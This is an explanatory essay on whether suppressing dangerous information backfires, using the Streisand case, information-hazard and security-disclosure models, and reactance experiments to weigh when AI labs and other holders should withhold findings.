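# Does suppressing dangerous information amplify it, and what follows for AI disclosure

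## What counts as suppressing information, and what counts as amplifying it

The Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to hide information attracts publicity that spreads it further. The name comes from Barbra Streisand's lawsuit over a photograph. People now invoke the effect in arguments about far more dangerous material, including weapon designs, software flaws, and the findings and models that AI companies withhold for fear of helping attackers. Suppression here means any act by which someone tries to keep information from an audience. If suppression regularly spread such material, withholding it would be counterproductive.

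Kenneth Adelman, a retired software entrepreneur, photographed the California coast from a helicopter and posted more than 12,000 pictures online so that people could track building and erosion. Image 3850 showed the singer Barbra Streisand's Malibu house, and a visitor to the site had labelled it "Streisand Estate, Malibu". In May 2003 Streisand sued for $50 million. Adelman's lawyers responded with the site's download records, which Techdirt's *Twenty Years Ago Today* (2023) quotes. Between 14 February, when the site added a download tool, and the day Adelman received the complaint, people had used the tool to download Image 3850 six times, and two of those downloads were by Streisand's own lawyers. The suit then made headlines around the world, and the site had 420,000 visits in a month, according to the BBC's *The Streisand Effect*. A judge dismissed the case that December, and Streisand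 had to pay $177,000 in legal fees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Orders Streisand to Pay $177,000 for Photographer’s Legal Fees* (2004). Mike Masnick, Techdirt's founder, coined the term "Streisand effect" in January 2005, while writing about a beach resort's legal threat over a picture of a urinal.

The two famous numbers measure different things. Six is the number of times one image was downloaded, and 420,000 is the number of visits to a website with 12,000 images on it. *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (Jansen and Martin, 2015) reports the larger figure as downloads. More people had also seen the picture before the suit than had downloaded it. Adelman guessed in an interview with Greenlee, in *Techie protects coastline*, that nine to 15 people might have looked at it in some months. Streisand's strategy still failed, since the site got over 100,000 hits on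 the day the news broke. But "from six to 420,000" overstates what anyone knows about how far the photograph itself spread.

### Attention, access, ability and harm

Arguments about whether suppression backfires tend to conflate four outcomes. Attention is the number of people who look for the information or talk about it. Access is the number who actually get it. Ability to act is what those people can do with it that they could not do before. Harm is the damage they then do with it. Any of the first three can rise without the next one rising, because some people search and find nothing, some find a document they cannot use, and some could use it but do not want to.

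The Streisand case has good figures for attention and rough ones for access, but none for other kinds of amplification. American Journalism Review reported that, according to the judge, *People* magazine had published similar photographs of the house, inside and out, with Streisand's permission before the suit. Streisand was worried about safety. In her June statement, *Software Tycoon Uses Streisand’s Name to Promote His Website* (2003), she complained that Adelman's site linked her name to an exact location. The lawsuit surely made many more people aware of that link, but a count of visits can't show whether any of them was a stalker. For safety, who the visitors are matters far more than how many there are, since six downloads that included one by a burglar would be worse than 420,000 by curious people.

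A rise in searches is therefore weak evidence of a rise in harm. Suppose that 10,000 people a month search for instructions for making a poison, and 20% of them find a version that works. The authorities then take down the best copies, newspapers report it, and the number of people searching doubles to 20,000, but only 10% of them succeed. Attention has doubled, but the number of people who find working instructions is still 2,000 a month. Even if that number had risen, the newcomers would be people who searched because of a news story, and there is no reason to assume that as many of them are would-be poisoners as among the original 10,000. Harm can also rise without a spike in searches, for example when a method passes quietly among a few dozen capable criminals.

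In one real case, attention to a danger and reading about it increased, but no weapon followed. *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna for the Combating Terrorism Center, quotes an April 1999 message in which Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda told a colleague that the group had only become aware of biological weapons when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns". Public warnings, with no attempt at suppression, led the group to read up on the subject and start a programme. The programme failed, but it would be unsafe to rely on that happening every time.

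Researchers mostly measure attention, because it leaves records. In *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media*, for example, Xue, Magno and colleagues (2016) used data from Google Trends and Twitter to look for Streisand effects. They studied people who wanted search engines to stop showing old news stories about them. Attention was a sensible measure there, because strangers' attention is much of the harm to someone trying to live down a past conviction. It is a poor proxy for the risk that a reader will use information to build something dangerous.

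### The comparison with doing nothing

Suppression backfires when it leaves more people with the information, or more people seeking it, than inaction would have. The Streisand effect is the kind of backfire caused by publicity about the attempt to suppress. Comparing the number of such people before and after a ban is not enough to show that it backfired, because the number might have risen without the ban.

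The missing comparison is easy to fill in for Image 3850. Interest had been low for months, and visitors to the whole site had made 14,418 downloads over the same period, a little more than one per picture. Nothing suggests that hundreds of thousands of people were about to take an interest in this photograph of Malibu. Another case often cited as a Streisand effect is the blog of Martha Payne, a nine-year-old in Scotland who photographed her school lunches. In 2012 the local council banned the photographs, the ban became national news, and the council gave way. Jansen and Martin note that the blog had already drawn 3 million hits in two months, after the chef Jamie Oliver praised it. The ban brought the council bad publicity, but it is much harder to judge how many readers it added, because the blog was already growing fast.

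The comparison is even harder for an unpublished discovery, because "doing nothing" would mean publishing as usual, and someone else may be about to find the same result. If that rediscovery is a month away, secrecy delays the result's spread by a month. An outsider who later sees the result spread may think the secrecy failed, even though it caused that delay.

Jansen and Martin object that a collection of Streisand effects has no control group, because it leaves out successful censorship that hardly anyone knows about. In their best example, Soviet censors cut passages that no longer suited the party line from Lenin's "complete" works and concealed the cuts, which went undetected until the archives opened after 1991. Even *Censorship is Futile* (2014), an essay on state censorship, concedes that the effect does not always appear.

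Requests to Google give some idea of how large the unseen group might be. Since a European court ruling in 2014, people have been able to ask search engines to drop certain results for searches on their own names. *Privacy, freedom of expression, and the right to be forgotten in Europe* (2025) reports that Google had received over 588,000 such requests by August 2017 and had removed roughly 43% of the web addresses it had evaluated. Very few of the people who asked became famous for asking. Some may have suffered smaller backfires that never reached the news, so we know how many requests were made but not how often they backfired. Studies of blocks and takedowns, discussed later, have tried to measure how often suppression backfires.

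### The forms of suppression

Suing a photographer is a public and late way to suppress information. Other methods start before any outsider has seen the information, and some leave no trace. The table lists the main forms of suppression, roughly in order of how early someone intervenes.

| Form | What the holder does | Who already has the information | What outsiders can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
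| Not publishing | Keeps the whole result private | The finder, and anyone who has found it independently | Nothing, unless the finder announces it or someone leaks it |
| Redacting | Publishes the result without some details | The public has the outline; the finder has the rest | Usually the gap |
| Delaying | Publishes later, after a fix or on a set date | The finder, and anyone the finder tells early | Nothing, or an announced date |
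| Tiered access | Gives the material only to vetted people, in levels that match the risk | A group that grows with each person admitted | Often the rules, and the fact that the material exists |
| Removal after release | Takes down, blocks or hides something already public | Everyone who read it or kept a copy | A missing page, a notice or a court case |
| Refusal | Trains an AI model to decline all or part of a request | Often the public, since models learn largely from published text | The refusal itself, each time a user meets one |

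Withholding, in what follows, means the first two rows: the finder does not publish, or publishes with pieces missing.

The last column describes tendencies, and the same form can be quiet or loud depending on how someone carries it out. Streisand tried both. In February 2003, three months before the suit, a lawyer sent Adelman a private letter demanding that he stop "photographing and displaying and identifying" the house (quoted in Boing Boing, 2003). In her June statement, Streisand described the first request more modestly, as one to take the name off. The letter did not work, but it did not backfire either, since the download log covering the following months has only six entries. The lawsuit pursued much the same aim in public, although according to Techdirt, Streisand's lawyers tried to file it under seal and apparently botched the attempt.

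Attempts to keep the suppression itself secret can also fail, which gives journalists a second story. In 2009 the commodity trader Trafigura obtained a British court order that stopped the press from reporting a parliamentary question about the dumping of toxic waste in Ivory Coast, or mentioning the order itself. *The Guardian* told its readers that it could not report something said in Parliament, Twitter users worked out the rest overnight, and Trafigura gave up by midday. Jansen and Martin, who recount the case, observe that a three-year-old incident had become a much larger story about press freedom. The order was much weaker than it looked because the question was already on the parliamentary record, where readers could find it with only a hint.

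That is why the third column matters as much as the fourth. Someone who has told nobody can still keep a secret, but removing a public page only makes it harder to find, and people with copies may care enough to repost them. Google's removals are a mild version of this. The company hides a link from searches on the person's name, while the article stays on the newspaper's site and still appears in other searches. Google also notifies the site's owner, and several British news organisations responded by republishing lists of the hidden links. Xue and colleagues found 283 such links by December 2015. Mario Costeja González, the Spaniard whose lawsuit established the right to these removals, won but ended up with his name on thousands of websites. His attempt backfired, but the procedure may well have worked for many of the people who used it afterwards.

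Refusal by an AI model differs from other forms of suppression because the company that trains the model often does not control the information, which is also in textbooks and on web pages. The company controls a convenient way of getting the facts, assembled and explained. A refusal can therefore reduce someone's ability to act even if the underlying facts remain as accessible as before.

### Information hazards and disclosure

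So far, "dangerous information" has covered both a singer's address and a biological weapon. *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), draws finer distinctions. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, one of Bostrom's examples. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without further help, such as using a fission reaction to make a bomb. An attention hazard requires no new information. An adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm, so a government that talks constantly about defending against viral attacks may be telling its enemies where to look. Al-Zawahiri's message about biological weapons describes almost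 exactly this effect.

The distinctions matter because suppression that deals with one hazard may do nothing about another. Redaction can remove the sequence from a paper but leave the idea. Bostrom adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed at it. A laboratory that announces a breakthrough therefore releases the idea and gives others a reason to pay attention to it, even if it keeps the method secret.

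Bostrom also asserts that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion "often backfire", partly because an adversary may infer that a concealed idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. This is good evidence that a ban can attract readers, but it doesn't show whether anyone used the contents to do damage. "Often" is Bostrom's judgement, since the paper catalogues possible harms without estimating how common they are.

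People who look for flaws in software routinely have to decide what to release. Their findings are dual-use, because the details that let a manufacturer repair a program also let a criminal break into it. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes the flaw and its technical details at once so that users can protect themselves and the manufacturer is pressed to act, but attackers learn of the flaw at the same time. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, usually the manufacturer, and tells the public once a fix exists or a deadline has passed. This second policy combines delay with a simple kind of tiered access. It sets a deadline because a manufacturer with unlimited time may never fix the flaw, while users keep running a program that someone else may already know how to attack.

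## Why withholding could draw attention, and why it could work

Suppressing information can draw attention to it only if someone notices the suppression. That person may infer that the information is valuable, want it because it is forbidden, or get angry at whoever is hiding it. But suppression also makes information harder to get, and most people do not try very hard to find it. Which effect matters more depends on who is looking and what they would do with the information.

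### Silence as evidence

Bostrom worried that an adversary would take concealment as a sign that the information is valuable. That inference can be strong. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI lab has found a way to attack some widely used system. Labs that have found an attack would stay silent 90% of the time, while labs that haven't would stay silent 20% of the time, because they would usually publish a report that the system withstood testing. Out of 100 such labs, 9 of the 10 with an attack would be silent, as would 18 of the 90 without one. Nine of the 27 silent labs would therefore have an attack, so silence alone raises the observer's estimate from 10% to 33%.

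These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows that the inference depends on how much more likely a lab is to stay silent when it has something to hide (here, 4.5 times as likely). If labs that found nothing also kept quiet 60% of the time, the same silence would raise the estimate only to 14%. If a lab never discusses such tests, whatever they show, the observer learns nothing from its silence. A lab can therefore conceal a finding better if it decides what to publish before it knows the results.

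Commercial secrecy also makes withholding a less clear signal. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises later work by the law professor Peter Swire, which separates the security motive for secrecy from the competitive one, such as protecting trade secrets. Outsiders often can't tell which motive led a company to withhold something.

A public announcement removes this ambiguity. If a lab says it has found an attack and is withholding the details, an observer who believes it goes from 10% to nearly 100% confidence that an attack exists. Knowing only that helps the observer little if working out the method takes years of rare expertise, but it helps a lot if the hard part was guessing that there was anything to find. The lab may still have a good reason to speak, such as getting people to switch to a safer system.

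Trying to stop someone else from publishing can also reveal sensitive information. In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu analysed how terrorists might poison the American milk supply, and they briefed government and industry months before their article came out. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services still tried to block it. Shapiro and Siegel point out in *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (2010) that this objection made sense only if the officials knew that dairies had not fixed the weaknesses. A hostile observer following the dispute could have drawn the same conclusion.

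### Forbidden material and public anger

People may also want something simply because they are not supposed to have it, however useful they think it is. Jansen and Martin trace this idea to the Roman historian Tacitus, who wrote that readers eagerly sought works censored by Nero when owning them was dangerous, and forgot them once they were easy to get. Film promoters have sought restrictive age ratings to attract viewers in this way. The next section covers psychologists' experiments on the attraction of banned material. If the effect is real, it probably adds mostly casual readers, since someone planning an attack already has a reason to look.

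Anger, by contrast, leads people to distribute the material themselves. When the US government pressed internet companies to cut off WikiLeaks in 2010, activists set up hundreds of copies of the site. Anger can also lead a plaintiff to drop a claim that looked legally sound. Phillip Bonaffini's wife died of an infection that he blamed on heart surgery at Bridgeport Hospital in Connecticut, and he settled his lawsuit on condition that he not discuss the case. In 2002 the Chicago Tribune quoted him in a story about hospital infections, and the hospital sued him. It quickly dropped the suit after national news organisations picked up the story of the grieving husband.

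Jansen and Martin argue that a censor's behaviour strongly affects how much anger follows, and they list five tactics for reducing it:

- covering up the censorship itself
- devaluing the person on the receiving end
- reinterpreting events, by lying, playing down the consequences, blaming others or choosing a flattering description
- using official channels, such as courts, to make the outcome look fair
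- intimidating people, or rewarding them for keeping quiet.

Streisand made poor use of these tactics. Jansen and Martin think she would have had a chance if the public had never noticed the suit. She did not disparage Adelman or campaign to present the matter as one of privacy. Her $50 million demand might have frightened him into giving way in private, but it made people angrier once they heard about it. American officials did much better with the CIA's plots against Fidel Castro. Jansen and Martin say they used all five tactics and kept the plots at least deniable for 15 years, until a Senate investigation in 1975.

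This list only partly fits an AI lab that withholds its own finding because it fears misuse. Covering up fits easily, since the lab can say nothing. Devaluing the target hardly fits, because the lab is not silencing anyone else, and so the story lacks the underdog who makes stories like Bonaffini's so appealing. Devaluing would fit if the lab tried to stop an employee or an outside researcher from talking. Confidentiality agreements would then count as intimidation or reward, and Jansen and Martin describe settlements with gag orders as censorship that the censor has bought.

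The other two tactics are harder to judge. A lab that says the details would help criminals is describing its conduct favourably, but the description may be true. A panel of outside experts could be a real check or could exist only for appearances. The model describes how outrage rises and falls, so it doesn't help an outsider tell an honest safety decision from a self-serving one. In the model, exposure is also the natural remedy for censorship. Exposing a dangerous result could do the damage the lab was trying to prevent, but someone still has to be able to find out whether the lab is citing safety to hide something embarrassing.

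### Small obstacles, and the people they stop

Information doesn't have to be secret for most people to miss it. In 1996 the New Zealand investigator Nicky Hager published *Secret Power*, a detailed account of Echelon, a spying system run by the United States and four allies. Jansen and Martin report that it reached only a small audience of people already concerned about surveillance, and that most of the public knew nothing of such programmes until Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. The trouble of finding and reading a specialist book was obstacle enough. They also think that the powerful side usually wins: schools and employers ban things all the time without any backfire. (An obstacle in front of something people use every day can teach them to get round it, which is the gateway effect, discussed later.)

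Unfortunately, the few who persist may be the malicious ones. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models this problem using game theory. Hackers choose between looking for flaws in an "open" system, which takes no effort to examine, and a "closed" one, which takes some effort because its owner hides how it works. Whoever finds a flaw first wins. Well-meaning hackers report flaws and get them fixed, while malicious ones exploit or sell them. A hacker's chance of winning depends on skill, which has the same distribution in both groups, but malicious hackers generally gain more from winning.

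Suppose a flaw is worth 10 to a criminal and 2 to an honest researcher, and examining the closed system costs 3. The researcher will never examine it, because the cost exceeds the reward. The criminal will examine it whenever competition over the open system is so strong that the chance of finding a flaw first is at least 30 percentage points better at the closed one. Only criminals, then, ever look at the closed system in this example. Park and Park prove more generally that, with two hackers and a reward to the criminal of at least twice the cost of looking, the winner at the closed system is likelier to be a criminal than the winner at the open one. With enough hackers, the closed system is also likelier overall to fall to a criminal first, provided that criminals are sufficiently overrepresented among those who value flaws most.

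If looking for flaws takes so much effort that even criminals don't try, the argument fails and secrecy works. The argument also covers only who finds a flaw first, not how long that takes. A closed system with very few searchers may go unbroken for years, which its owner would reasonably count as a success. And honest searchers help only if the flaws they find get fixed. The model is therefore a good reason not to hide the design of a product that its maker can fix, but a much weaker reason to publish a recipe for something nobody can defend against.

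### How likely does backfire have to be?

Now put the two forces together. Let the audience that information would reach without suppression be 1. If suppression holds, only a share *s* of that audience gets it. If suppression backfires, which happens with probability *p*, the audience is *a* times the normal one. The expected audience is then

(1 − *p*)*s* + *pa*.

This is smaller than 1 only if *p* is below (1 − *s*)/(*a* − *s*). If successful suppression cuts the audience to a fifth (*s* = 0.2) and a backfire multiplies it by ten (*a* = 10), the limit is 0.8/9.8, or about 8%. If only audience size matters, suppression is therefore worth trying at a 5% chance of backfire but not at 10%. The limit is very sensitive to the size of the backfire, rising to 44% if a backfire only doubles the audience and falling to 0.8% if it multiplies the audience by 100.

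For dangerous information, who is in the audience matters as well as how large it is. Suppose a tiny minority are would-be attackers, with their own values of *s* and *a*. The table shows two cases with different assumptions about the attackers but the same figures for the whole audience. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| Group | *s* | *a* | Suppression shrinks the group if *p* is below | Expected size at *p* = 6% | Expected size at *p* = 20% |
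|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole audience | 0.2 | 10 | 8% | 0.79 | 2.16 |
| Attackers, if publicity brings in few new ones | 0.6 | 1.5 | 44% | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Attackers, if obstacles stop few and publicity brings in many | 0.9 | 3 | 5% | 1.03 | 1.32 |

With a 20% chance of backfire, suppression more than doubles the expected audience. But under the milder assumption, 22% fewer attackers get the information, because nearly all the people suppression adds to the audience are harmless. With a 6% chance of backfire, suppression shrinks the total audience by about a fifth, but under the harsher assumption, slightly more attackers get the information than without suppression.

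Attackers also differ in what they can do with a document. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. An elite intelligence agency might find the result anyway, and a novice might not know what to do with it. Who falls in the zone depends on what is published. A scientific insight helps skilled people who could not quite have reached it alone, while finished code helps people who could never have written it. So a lab that publishes an idea and withholds working code keeps the result from unskilled attackers but hardly from skilled ones.

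### Swire's model of attackers and defenders

Suppressing information about a security flaw hides it from people who would repair it as well as from attackers. Computer security experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while a wartime slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, concluded that both are often wrong. His model classifies situations by how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* lists the four resulting situations as follows.

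| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain: it makes little difference to security | Open source: disclose |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell selected defenders |

Whether secrecy works depends largely on how many tries an attacker gets. A hidden minefield works best against the first soldiers to cross it, who can't easily try again, while a hacker can probe a firewall thousands of times and tell others what worked. *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004) ties the value of secrecy to the number of attacks, how much attackers learn from each, and how well they communicate. When all three are high, attackers will soon learn the secret anyway, so hiding it mainly hurts defenders. Disclosure also does more good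 when many people need to protect themselves and nobody can reach only the friendly ones or order them to install a fix. An army can warn its own units, but the maker of a popular program has no chain of command over its users.

Swire posted the draft to a mailing list of security specialists, who criticized it sharply. He argued there that attackers sometimes lack continuous access to a program, for example because it runs on someone else's system. Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, replied that this confused two meanings of "attack". Researchers usually attack a copy of a program on their own computer, which they can reset as often as they like, and this differs from attacking someone else's live machine. The distinction improves Swire's model more than it damages it, because it shows that secrecy about a program protects less once people can get their own copy. Aitel's stronger objection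 was that Swire never defined what makes secrecy "effective" and offered no way to test the claim.

Others doubted that anyone could put values on the model's variables. In *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), the security blogger Shostack objected that it is very hard to estimate how much an attacker learns from each attempt, and that a defender who guesses too low will rely on a secret that attackers already know. Swire agreed that this is often hard to judge. The model rates its variables only as "high" or "low", without numbers, and it is hard to see how well criminals share what they know.

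Barry Fitzgerald, whose critique Swire called thoughtful, found the contrast between soldiers and programmers overdrawn. Open source advocates want people to be able to inspect software they have received, which doesn't commit the advocates to publishing everything they write. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* adds that cryptographers keep secrets all the time, but choose them carefully. They rely on a secret key, which they can replace if it leaks, and assume that the enemy knows the method. A navy can't do this with a troopship, because the ship's route is the secret. These objections don't refute the basic comparison, but they make it more useful to ask which secret the defence needs and what happens when it gets out than to ask whether secrecy is good in general.

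Shapiro and Siegel's work on terrorism shows how the risks of publishing and withholding could be compared numerically. In their simplest case, publishing a weakness at one site makes terrorists likelier to know about it but makes an attack less likely to succeed, because people improve the defences. Suppose that terrorists attack if they know of the weakness, and that publication raises the chance they know to 90% but cuts an attack's chance of success from 50% to 20%. The risk after publication is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. The risk before publication is half the chance that terrorists already know, so publication reduces the risk if that chance is above 36% and increases it if it is below. To estimate that chance, Shapiro and Siegel suggest asking how easily an outsider could observe the weakness. Anyone can see tank cars of dangerous chemicals passing near the US Capitol, but it would take substantial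 research to discover that airport swabs miss a certain explosive.

Telling only selected defenders, a compromise between publishing and withholding, requires knowing whom to tell. Wein and Manas Baveja used public data on fingerprint readers to show that terrorists could get past an American border-screening system by reducing the quality of their prints. They also found that scanning more fingers when the prints were poor would fix the problem. The programme's managers had never considered the trick, so they had never sent the data to experts who might spot it. A lab that shares a finding only with a short list of trusted people might likewise leave out the person who would have solved the problem.

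### Shevlane and Dafoe on AI research

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers borrowed too much of their case for disclosure from computer security. They were prompted by critics who used arguments about software flaws to attack OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay releasing its text generator GPT-2. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. They ask the same about defenders, and also how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

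Software flaws compare well on these last questions because programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only simple and complete remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear technology is worse still, since a centrifuge blueprint helps a country make a bomb without helping its neighbours protect themselves.

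Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often resembles these harder cases because it exploits how people live together. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. This exploits the way people recognise each other by voice, which no software update can change. Software that detects fakes has limits. Grover is a model that writes fake news articles, and its developers found that articles that slipped past its detector were harder to catch afterwards unless the detector trained on many new examples. Detecting fake voices on the telephone might also require listening in on everyone's calls. Large platforms such as Facebook employ many AI researchers, who may well discover defensive insights without anyone publishing them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of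 cases, and more often than in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of open science, which could still make publication worthwhile.

Shevlane and Dafoe make software disclosure look better than it is because they have coordinated disclosure in mind. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on flaws that became public through full and limited disclosure, and finds that full disclosure brought faster and more widespread attacks. The gap between software and AI may therefore be smaller than it looks if someone publishes before a fix is ready.

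Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want across the whole field. That makes sense for a rule meant for everyone, since otherwise each lab could excuse itself by pointing at the others, but it is a poor way to predict what one lab's silence will achieve. If a rival is about to publish, withholding only delays the release, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders can do in that time. Researchers have measured how often different people find the same software flaw, and this report gives those figures later.

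The hardest objection for Shevlane and Dafoe to answer is that "AI research" is too broad to have a single balance between attack and defence. They accept that different strands of research need separate assessment, but their general conclusion rests on misuse that exploits social habits. If an AI system finds flaws in web browsers, programmers can repair them, so the case for telling the programmers is about as strong as it is for flaws that a person found. Defenders can do much less about a method for imitating voices, so publishing it mainly helps people who want to make fraudulent calls.

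## Experiments on how people respond to banned and restricted material

Tacitus thought that Nero's censorship made people want the censored books. Psychologists have tested this idea by offering people something, taking it away and asking how much they want it. People usually say they want it more, but they may not act on that desire. When two economists gave students in Beijing a free tool to bypass China's internet censorship, nearly half never switched it on.

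### Censored speeches

Worchel, Arnold and Baker (1975), in *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change*, recruited 194 psychology students at the University of North Carolina to listen to a taped speech. Some expected it to argue for keeping police off university campuses, a position most students opposed. Others expected it to argue for mixed dormitories, which most supported. The experimenter then told everyone except the control groups that an outside group had objected and that nobody could hear the tape. The outside group was either the YM-YWCA, which students liked, or the John Birch Society, a right-wing organisation they disliked. To make the censor look expert, the experimenter told half of these students that it had just spent two years studying the subject. The control groups heard nothing about censorship and still expected to hear the tape.

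Students rated how much they wanted to hear the speech from 1 ("very much") to 21 ("very little"). For the dormitory speech, the control group averaged 10.5 and the censored groups averaged between 4.9 and 5.9, so the ban made students want to hear it more. It also shifted their opinions towards the speaker's. On a similar scale of agreement, the control group averaged 16.4 for the case against campus police, well on the side of disagreement. Most of the censored groups averaged between 11 and 12.4, close to neutral, although nobody had heard the argument.

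The usual explanation is reactance, a theory that the psychologist Jack Brehm set out in 1966. People feel an unpleasant urge to restore a freedom they thought they had when someone threatens it. They may want the forbidden thing more, adopt the forbidden opinion, or turn against whoever is restricting them. The YM-YWCA became less popular with most of the students whose tape it had blocked, while the John Birch Society was already too unpopular to lose much support.

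In the one exception, the YM-YWCA appeared to be expert and blocked the speech against campus police, and students wanted to hear the speech less than the control group did, with an average of 13.9. They sided with the censor because they liked it and disliked the speech. This result may be encouraging for an AI lab that withholds a method of attack, since the lab is plainly expert and most people don't want anyone to use the method. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from only six small groups of students and opposing a speech is not much like fearing a weapon.

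Worchel and colleagues also inferred that a censor gains nothing by explaining itself, because these students rated the YM-YWCA's reasons no higher than other students did. That inference goes further than their data, because they never gave some students a good explanation and others a bad one.

In some sessions of an earlier experiment by Worchel and Arnold (1973), the experimenter overruled the censor and promised to play the tape. In those sessions, students who heard that a group they liked objected to the speech were less interested in it than students who heard of no objection. When the ban stood, the same group's objection made students more interested. A respected organisation may therefore put people off material more effectively by advising against it than by forbidding it.

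Curiosity could also explain these results, without reactance. People are curious about many things that nobody has banned. *The seductive lure of curiosity* (FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama, 2020) reviews experiments in which people paid money or risked electric shocks for information of no practical use to them. The students in the 1975 control groups were about to have their curiosity satisfied, while the censored students had just learned that theirs would not be. Another group, told that the tape recorder had broken, would have helped to separate the effect of censorship from that of disappointment.

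In all these experiments, people lost something they were expecting. Readers who lose access to a public web page are in a similar position, but few people expect to see a lab's unpublished research. If reactance depends on losing a freedom, withholding a result before publication should provoke less reactance than removing it afterwards. None of the experiments on censored speeches tested this.

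### Warning labels on films and games

Warning labels can feel like orders, even though they restrict nothing by themselves. In 1996 Brad Bushman and Angela Stack published three experiments on labels for violent television films. College students read one-paragraph descriptions of invented films, some with a warning in capital letters between asterisks. According to Wren's summary in *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*, warnings made the violent films more attractive, especially when they came from the US Surgeon General. The effect was particularly strong among people who scored high on a test of reactance, which asked whether they often did the opposite of what they were told. A label that advised "viewer discretion" also attracted more interest than one that only mentioned violence.

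The Surgeon General's effect suggests that expertise may not prevent a backfire. In the 1975 experiment, an expert censor reduced interest only when students both liked the censor and opposed the speech, and people choosing a violent film may have no objection to violence. Someone looking for a way to break into computers may likewise have no objection to doing so, so a lab's good reputation would probably do little to deter them.

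*Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof, 2012) summarises a 2003 meta-analysis by Bushman and Joanne Cantor of research on age ratings and warnings. The average effect size was a modest 0.25 among males and almost zero (0.003) among females. Labels put off children under eight, became more attractive with age until about 22, and then lost their appeal.

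Gosselt and colleagues suspected that even this overstated the effect outside the laboratory. Most earlier researchers had given people a few lines about a film and a very prominent warning, which left them little else to judge it by. Gosselt and colleagues showed 657 Dutch schoolchildren the full covers of real but unfamiliar DVDs and games, with the official age and content symbols at their normal size. The children rated each product's appeal out of 10. The average was 6.00 with no age symbol, 6.02 when the symbol showed that the child was old enough, and 6.01 when it showed that the child was too young.

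Content warnings made no difference to the teenagers and put the younger children off slightly, with averages of 6.12 with warnings and 6.45 without. Even the 270 children who scored high on both rebelliousness and thrill-seeking showed no attraction to the labelled products. The study was large enough that it would very likely have detected an effect of the average size in the meta-analysis. It did not exactly repeat Bushman and Stack's work, and some children may have overlooked the symbols, though people outside a laboratory overlook small symbols too. Reactance seems to need a restriction that people notice and that stands out against everything else they know about the product.

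Greater desire doesn't always change what people do, either. In *Forbidden Fruit*, Mann and Ward (2001) told some participants not to eat a particular food and encouraged others to choose to avoid it. Both groups thought about the food more, but only those given the order wanted it more, and even they did not overeat it. Similarly, a researcher who agrees to delay a paper may feel less urge to resist than one who receives a legal threat, although findings about food may not apply to decisions about scientific careers.

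### Free access to blocked news

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, observed what people read when they could get past real censorship. According to their 2018 draft, they recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing and set aside 331 who already used tools to get round the national firewall. They randomly gave 963 of the others a free 18-month subscription to a fast tool that normally cost $25 a month. The tool recorded which foreign websites these students visited.

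For four months, the researchers also encouraged 650 of the 963 to read foreign news. In the first two months, these participants received newsletters listing blocked news sites and describing how foreign coverage differed from Chinese coverage. In the next two, they could take four short quizzes and earn $2.50 for each correct answer. The answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*, which the firewall blocks.

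Access alone had very little effect. Only 55% of the students who received the tool without encouragement activated it, while 86% of those who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated their account within a week. Active users of the tool spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news.

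Chen and Yang doubt that fear of the authorities is the explanation. They had told students that the tool logged their browsing, and most of the men and women in the study still used it to visit pornographic sites at least once. That shows they had little fear of embarrassment, but they could still have feared political punishment. The quizzes are better evidence, because a student who was seriously afraid of the state would be unlikely to visit a banned newspaper for $2.50.

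The newsletters had no visible effect on reading, but the quizzes did. During the quizzes, encouraged students who had activated the tool spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on *The New York Times*. That is not much, but the newspaper's paying American subscribers spent only 12.9 minutes. In the year after the payments ended, students assigned to encouragement read the paper for 3.4 minutes a week more than those with access alone, even counting everyone who never activated the tool as zero. The encouraged students read much more in weeks when Chinese media ignored a big story. In the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth, their reading time was 157% above its average.

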